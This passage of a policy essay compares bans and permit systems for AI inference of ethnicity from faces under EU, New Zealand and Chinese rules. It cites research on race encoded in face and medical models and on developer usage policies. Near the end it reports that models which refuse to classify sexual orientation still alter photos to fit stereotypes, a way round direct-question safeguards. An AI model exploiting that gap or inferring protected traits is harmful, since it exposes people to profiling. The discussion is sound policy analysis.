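Suppose a shopping centre installs cameras above its entrances. Software assigns each visitor to one of four groups (White, Black, East Asian or South Asian) and records the label and the time. It stores no names or photographs, and the centre uses these records to choose tenants and advertising.

The EU ban almost certainly applies to the centre's system. The software categorises people by their faces and labels each visitor individually. It isn't ancillary to another service, because the shops can trade without it. The centre could claim that it records ethnic origin and not race, but this would be a weak defence when one of the categories is called "Black". Both the centre, which uses the system, and the vendor that sold it could be liable. Even if the ban didn't apply, the centre would still need a legal basis under the GDPR, and visitors don't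 give explicit consent by walking through a door.

The centre would break rule 10(5) of New Zealand's code by using the software, although the vendor could lawfully sell it. The centre might describe its log as statistics, but it would then need ethical oversight and approval. It would also have to show that no less intrusive method would work as well, even though it could survey its visitors instead. Finally, it would have to show that its private benefit substantially outweighed the risk to visitors' privacy. The code lets agencies test a system for up to a year before proving that it is necessary, but the ban on categorisation still applies during the test.

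China's 2023 draft rules would have forbidden the log without the visitors' consent. Under the final rules, cameras in public spaces must be necessary for public security, and the centre would break this requirement if its cameras also identified people. If they only labelled ethnicity, the rules might not apply, and the centre would have to consult China's general privacy law.

| | EU AI Act | New Zealand code | China's 2025 Measures |
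|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rule | Ban on inferring race, with ethnic origin in dispute | Ban on inferring ethnicity | No rule on ethnicity |
| Covers sellers | Yes | No | No |
| Exception for consent | No | No | No ban to lift |
| Research | Exempt if research is the sole purpose | Exempt from the ban with ethical approval | Exempt |
| Police | May label lawful datasets, and perhaps more | Need a serious threat or another listed exception | May use cameras necessary for public security |
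| Intelligence agencies | Outside the Act | Exempt from the ban | No special rule on ethnicity |
| Shopping-centre log | Almost certainly banned | Banned | Possibly not covered |

The European and New Zealand rules differ on cameras that record only skin tone. The EU's ban would apply to such a camera only if the centre's real aim was to infer race. In New Zealand, colour is itself a prohibited ground of discrimination, so sorting visitors by colour would probably be unlawful whatever the aim.

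New Zealand's rules are looser than the EU's in an emergency. Suppose police had good evidence that a man of a particular ethnicity was about to attack the centre, and the centre used its cameras to look for men of that ethnicity. New Zealand's exception for serious threats might allow this if nothing less intrusive would work. The EU's ban has no exception that clearly covers a private company in the same position, so the centre would have to leave the search to the police, and the disputed words about law enforcement might not cover them either.

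Neither the European ban nor the New Zealand code would stop the centre from paying someone to stand at the door and count visitors by apparent ethnicity. The AI Act applies only to AI systems, and the New Zealand code excludes systems that rely solely or primarily on human analysis. That person would probably make as many mistakes as the software, but could cover only one entrance at a time.

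## Choosing between a prohibition and a permit

Europe and New Zealand both start from a ban and then list exceptions. They could instead have allowed ethnic inference but required organisations to apply for approval. The choice depends only partly on whether any use is justified. A lawmaker who accepts some uses can still vote for a ban, because a legislature writes one rule for everybody, including people who will lie about what they are doing.

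Even if Risse and Zeckhauser are right about every condition profiling must meet, someone has to check whether a given system meets them. A consequentialist choosing a rule has to allow for how often that person gets it wrong.

### What each rule costs

A ban deprives society of the benefits of the good uses it blocks. Under a permit system, regulators will mistakenly approve some harmful uses and refuse some good ones, and reviewing every application costs money.

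Suppose 100 organisations want to use ethnic inference in a given year. Sixty of these uses would do good, worth 5 units each, and 40 would do 20 units of harm each. A regulator spends 30 units on reviewing the applications and approves 54 of the 60 good ones, which produces 270 units of benefit, or 240 after paying for the review. Approving all 40 harmful applications would cause 800 units of harm, so

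net benefit of permits = 240 − 800 × share of harmful applications approved

A ban that everyone obeys produces neither benefit nor harm. The permit system is therefore better if the regulator wrongly approves fewer than 30% of the harmful applications, and the ban is better above that rate. At 30%, permits produce no net benefit, even though the regulator decides 82 of the 100 applications correctly.

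The break-even rate changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Rate of wrong approvals above which a ban is better |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Twice as many harmful applications, same review budget | 15% |
| Other methods would achieve 3 of the 5 units of each good use | About 10% |
| Each harmful use does 5 units of harm instead of 20 | None, as permits are always better |

The number of harmful applications is likely to rise if the regulator becomes known for leniency. Other methods matter because a ban removes only the advantage that ethnic inference has over the next best option. A lender who can ask applicants their ethnicity loses less from a ban than a researcher who studies AI-generated faces.

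Risse and Zeckhauser's main claim is that profiling adds little to the harm that background injustice already does. If they are right, each mistaken approval does little harm, and permits look attractive even with a poor regulator. If profiling adds a lot of harm, permits require a good regulator. They don't measure the added harm, so a legislature can't tell from their argument which is the case.

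### Why regulators approve harmful uses

Regulators depend heavily on what applicants tell them. The Tony Blair Institute, which opposes a blanket ban, concedes that equality law is hard to apply to these systems because their design and use are often opaque. Police also have a reason to keep profiles secret, since publishing one may help people evade it. But a regulator can't work out whether the targeted group gains more than it loses without knowing whom the police stop and who the victims of the crime are.

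Some regulators also lack power. *Countermeasures* (Chang, 2022), a report for the British research organisation the Ada Lovelace Institute, describes a legal review of biometrics in England and Wales led by the barrister Matthew Ryder. A former Biometrics Commissioner told the review that the office was "too easy to side-line", because nobody in Parliament or government had to act on its recommendations. Scotland's commissioner is more independent because the Scottish Parliament, rather than the government, makes the appointment.

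The people Ryder's team interviewed also complained that the law let them object only after someone had broken a rule. Chang gives the example of nine schools in North Ayrshire that began using face recognition for lunch payments in 2021. The data protection regulator made enquiries after a public outcry. By then 97% of families had opted in, though some later said they weren't sure what they had agreed to. The cameras checked identity, not ethnicity, but an applicant for a permit to infer ethnicity could present a similar opt-in rate as proof of consent.

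Vendors want their systems approved. Facewatch, a company that looks for shoplifters, assessed its own system and found it necessary and proportionate. The Tony Blair Institute doubts that internal audits are credible or that governments could do all the auditing themselves, so it proposes an industry of independent auditors. This would help with capacity, but a vendor who can choose its auditor will probably avoid strict ones, so the regulator should assign auditors to vendors.

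A vague test makes all these problems worse. In January 2021, police in Lucknow, India, announced a plan for five cameras that would look for signs of distress in women's faces and alert officers. A regulator who asked only whether the purpose was serious and legitimate would have approved it, since the police wanted to reduce harassment. The Tony Blair Institute calls the plan ethically unacceptable because it put women under surveillance instead of the men harassing them. Risse and Zeckhauser's requirement of strong urgency has a similar weakness, because after a shocking crime officials will tend to see almost anything as urgent. A narrow factual condition, such as whether an auditor reports only totals, is easier to check.

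### Gentzel's argument from equal treatment

People who think ethnic inference violates rights may not accept that the choice depends on an error rate. In 2024 the philosopher Gentzel published a "liberal argument against facial discrimination", which runs roughly as follows:

1. Equal treatment before the law is essential to classical liberalism.
2. A government that discriminates without justification violates equal treatment.
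3. Government use of facial profiling could lead to unjustified discrimination.
4. Government use of facial profiling could therefore be incompatible with classical liberalism.

Gentzel uses "facial profiling" to mean software that purportedly infers character or criminality from the structure of a face. The main example is Faception, an Israeli company that has advertised classifiers for murderers, terrorists and paedophiles. Its chief technology officer said it had picked out nine of the 11 Paris attackers. That is a sensitivity of 82%, but without the specificity nobody can tell how many innocent people the software would flag.

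Gentzel supports the third premise with two imaginary worlds. In the first, the government watches people with a "murder-face" from childhood, before they have done anything wrong, and others come to shun them. The second is the same except that the government sorts people by race and watches the group with the highest crime rate. Gentzel expects readers to find the second world outrageous and to conclude that the first is wrong for the same reasons.

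The argument is about software that predicts crime from faces, but the second world describes ethnic inference directly. A police network that labels every face by ethnicity and watches one group because of its crime rate would already be doing much of what Gentzel describes. One objection to Faception doesn't apply to ethnic inference, though. There is very little evidence that a face reveals whether someone is a murderer, whereas software can label people's apparent ethnicity about as well as another observer could.

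Gentzel gives two reasons why the second world is unjust. One comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that it is arbitrary to treat people differently because of a trait that correlates with danger but doesn't cause it. This is a weak reason, because police rely on evidence of that kind all the time. Being tall doesn't cause anyone to commit a burglary, but if a witness saw a tall burglar, the police may reasonably look for a tall suspect. Risse and Zeckhauser need to claim only that race is sometimes evidence, not that it causes crime.

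The other reason is Hellman's view that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. It is more convincing here because the government has great power over the people it watches and may have mistreated their group before. It also applies even if the crime figures are right.

The argument concerns unequal treatment by governments, so it doesn't apply to ethnic inference by a shop or in an audit that treats nobody worse. Its conclusion is only that facial profiling "could" be incompatible with liberalism, which is also true of almost any police database. To justify a ban, a legislature needs to know how likely the injustice is, and that again depends on how well regulators would do their job.

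Gentzel doesn't ask for a general ban, and says the argument doesn't show the technology to be "immoral per se". He recommends that governments announce their use of it, publish the classifiers and training data, obtain consent by democratic vote and from the individuals affected, and submit to oversight by legislatures and courts. He cites a Massachusetts law that requires police to get a warrant or court order before using face recognition in a criminal investigation.

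These safeguards seem too weak for the wrong that Gentzel describes. A majority could vote openly for a system that watches only a minority, and the second world would then have both transparency and democratic consent. Individual consent would protect the minority, but people can't realistically give or refuse it every time they walk down a street. Gentzel says the recommendations are necessary but not sufficient. Someone who accepts the argument about the second world should refuse permits for that use altogether, however competent the regulator is.

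### Campaigners who want no exceptions

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, wants a ban without exceptions on a related practice, the remote identification of people in public places. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023) compares any exception, however small, to drilling a hole in a bucket. It also warned that the wide exceptions in an early draft of the AI Act could serve as a "blueprint" for mass surveillance.

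The GDPR already forbids most processing of biometric data, but EDRi says many vendors use the law's exceptions and unclear wording to run surveillance systems anyway, leaving the authorities to pursue them afterwards. If so, the rate of wrong approvals understates the problem, because some vendors decide for themselves that their systems are allowed.

Whether an exception defeats a ban depends on how much harmful use it lets through. In the example of 100 organisations, suppose that 30 of the 60 good uses are bias audits and that the legislature bans everything else. The exception preserves 150 units of benefit. If seven of the 40 harmful users pass themselves off as auditors, they do 140 units of harm and the exception is still just worth having. If eight do, it would be better to have no exception. Campaigners are right that harmful users get through exceptions, but far fewer should get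 through one that requires auditors to return only totals than through one for "public safety".

The exception also raises the standard for a full permit system. If no harmful user gets through the exception, a ban that includes it produces 150 units instead of none, so permits are better only when the regulator wrongly approves fewer than about 11% of harmful applications.

Another worry about permits is that applicants will naturally stress how useful a system would be, and a regulator who is impressed by this may pay too little attention to whether its labels mean anything. Engelmann (2023), in *Understanding the Legitimacy of Digital Socio-Technical Classification Systems*, analysed nearly 30,000 written justifications that people gave for their views on particular inferences from faces. They appealed both to whether an inference was sound and to whether it was useful, and Engelmann calls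 the pragmatic reasons a "legitimacy pitfall".

### Permits under strict conditions

The Tony Blair Institute proposes that governments sort systems by risk, banning the worst, restricting those that are risky but desirable, and setting a code of conduct for the mildest. It would ban software that infers sexual orientation, so its disagreement with campaigners is partly about which systems to ban. A legislature could adopt the framework and still ban live ethnic labelling by police.

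The institute also wants people to be able to opt out in most cases, because merely telling them about a system gives them no real choice. Opting out works for a website or a job interview. But a street camera could respect an opt-out only by recognising the person who had made it, so people would have to let the operator identify them to avoid being labelled.

Chang proposes a permit system stricter than most. Parliament would pass a new law covering identification and categorisation by companies and public bodies. An independent, properly funded national regulator would first check that a technology met scientific standards. It would then test whether each proposed use in public services or public places was proportionate, before anyone bought or switched on the system. The regulator would also publish a register of uses by public bodies, hear complaints, involve marginalised groups directly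 and keep monitoring systems after approval.

These measures address most causes of wrong approvals, though the scientific standards are hard to apply to ethnicity. A regulator can test an age estimator against birth certificates. To test an ethnicity classifier, the regulator has to decide whether the right answer is what people call themselves or what strangers call them, and a system could pass one test and fail the other.

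Until the law exists, Chang wants a moratorium on biometric categorisation in the public sector, public services and publicly accessible places. Starting with a moratorium makes sense in the example. Suppose a legislature thinks its new regulator is equally likely to approve 10% or 60% of harmful applications. The average is 35%, so permits would be expected to do 40 units of harm overall, and a ban is the better choice until the legislature learns more. It could estimate the actual rate by having the regulator decide trial applications that independent experts had already assessed.

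The British public appears to favour restricting police use of face recognition over banning it. In a survey that Chang cites, 65% opposed a complete ban and 55% wanted the government to limit police use to specific circumstances. These figures are only a rough guide to opinion on inferring ethnicity, because people who accept the identification of wanted suspects may feel differently about a system that labels everyone's ethnicity.

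### What a ban can reach

A ban on the capability itself, meaning any model from which someone can extract a person's ethnicity, would cover far more than the legislature intended. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, studied embeddings from a face recognition network trained only to tell people apart. A separate classifier used these embeddings to sort faces into four ethnic groups with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each group) of 90%, compared with 25% for guessing.

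They then tried to remove the ethnic information. Their method reduced the classifier's accuracy almost to chance, but the share of genuine matches that the system recognised fell from 97.6% to 79.6%, with the threshold set so that one in 1,000 comparisons between different people produced a false match. Hiding ethnicity completely means identifying people less reliably, because an embedding that identifies a person perfectly also determines their ethnic label if that person always has the same label.

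The removal was also incomplete. When Öztürk and colleagues trained new classifiers on faces more like the test faces, accuracy rose from 36% to 53% in one version. An inspector who used the wrong test could miss the information that remained. After an older method had supposedly erased gender, a simple classifier did no better than chance at identifying it, but a neural network was still right 96% of the time.

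Medical systems also encode race, even when they aren't trained to. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and scans, which doctors can't do reliably. They measured the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score for being Black than a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models reached 0.95 or more on chest X-rays. A model trained only to detect disease encoded enough about race to reach 0.86. Body mass index alone gave about 0.55 and the pattern of diseases about 0.6, so neither explains the result.

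Later work found the same in other data. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports that models trained only to outline the heart in scans encoded race so clearly that a classifier could separate Black from white patients with about 95% accuracy. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

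A model that encodes race doesn't necessarily use it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make this point in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, but they also found that disease models which encoded demographic traits more strongly tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. Models that encoded less were often fairer when tested on data from other hospitals. This is a reason to check how well a medical system works for each group, which requires knowing patients' race. A ban on the capability would outlaw scanner software and phones that unlock with a face, and would do little for patients.

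Banning a product is more practical when it has a recognisable function for inferring ethnicity, such as a menu option, than when ethnicity is one of many things a model can describe. *FaceLLM* (2025) presents a family of general models adapted to understand faces and tests them on race estimation along with age, expression, head position and much else. A vendor could sell such a model for reading expressions and leave customers to ask it about race.

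A ban on use covers all these models, because it applies to what someone does with them. People can still evade it by labelling faces on their own computers without anybody noticing, but they can evade a permit system in the same way, by not applying for a permit. If eight of the 40 harmful users in the example ignored whichever rule was in force, the break-even rate would rise from 30% to 37.5%. Evasion therefore helps the case for permits somewhat, mainly because law-abiding organisations still lose their good uses under a ban.

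### What developers forbid

Developers of general-purpose models have their own rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to classify individuals by their biometric data, including by "inferring sensitive attributes". OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* tells customers not to use its services to infer race from biometric data and leaves them responsible for obeying the law. Anthropic prohibits discriminatory practices based on race or ethnicity. On police work, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* says the company still restricts surveillance, profiling and biometric monitoring.

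Training a model to refuse makes such rules harder to break, but refusal rates vary by model and by group. *FaceXBench* (2025) found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 47% on a set of tasks that included estimating race, partly because it often declined to answer, while the best model scored 70%. *VISTA* (2026) asked six models about people in photographs, though not specifically about their ethnicity. GPT-4o-mini refused less than 2% of the time, while Phi-3.5-Vision refused between 49% and 65%, depending on the group. Qwen2-VL refused 51% of questions about Asian people and 35% of those about Black people. An auditor who relied on such a model would lose more data on some groups than on others, which could distort the audit.

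A model can also refuse to make an inference and still have learned the association behind it. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) gave two models 150 photographs and asked whether each person was gay or straight. Both consistently refused, so an inspector who tested only direct questions would have approved them. But both agreed to alter photographs to make people look "gay" or "straight", which requires some stereotype of how gay people look.

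OpenAI's policy combines a ban with a permit system. The company may exempt particular partners from some restrictions after reviewing the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. It could exempt a university that wants to audit real photographs for bias. It could also exempt a partner doing police work, since the policy's example of an approved use is national security and law enforcement, although the policy rules out mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI would then be judging its own customers' applications under a policy it can rewrite without a legislative vote.
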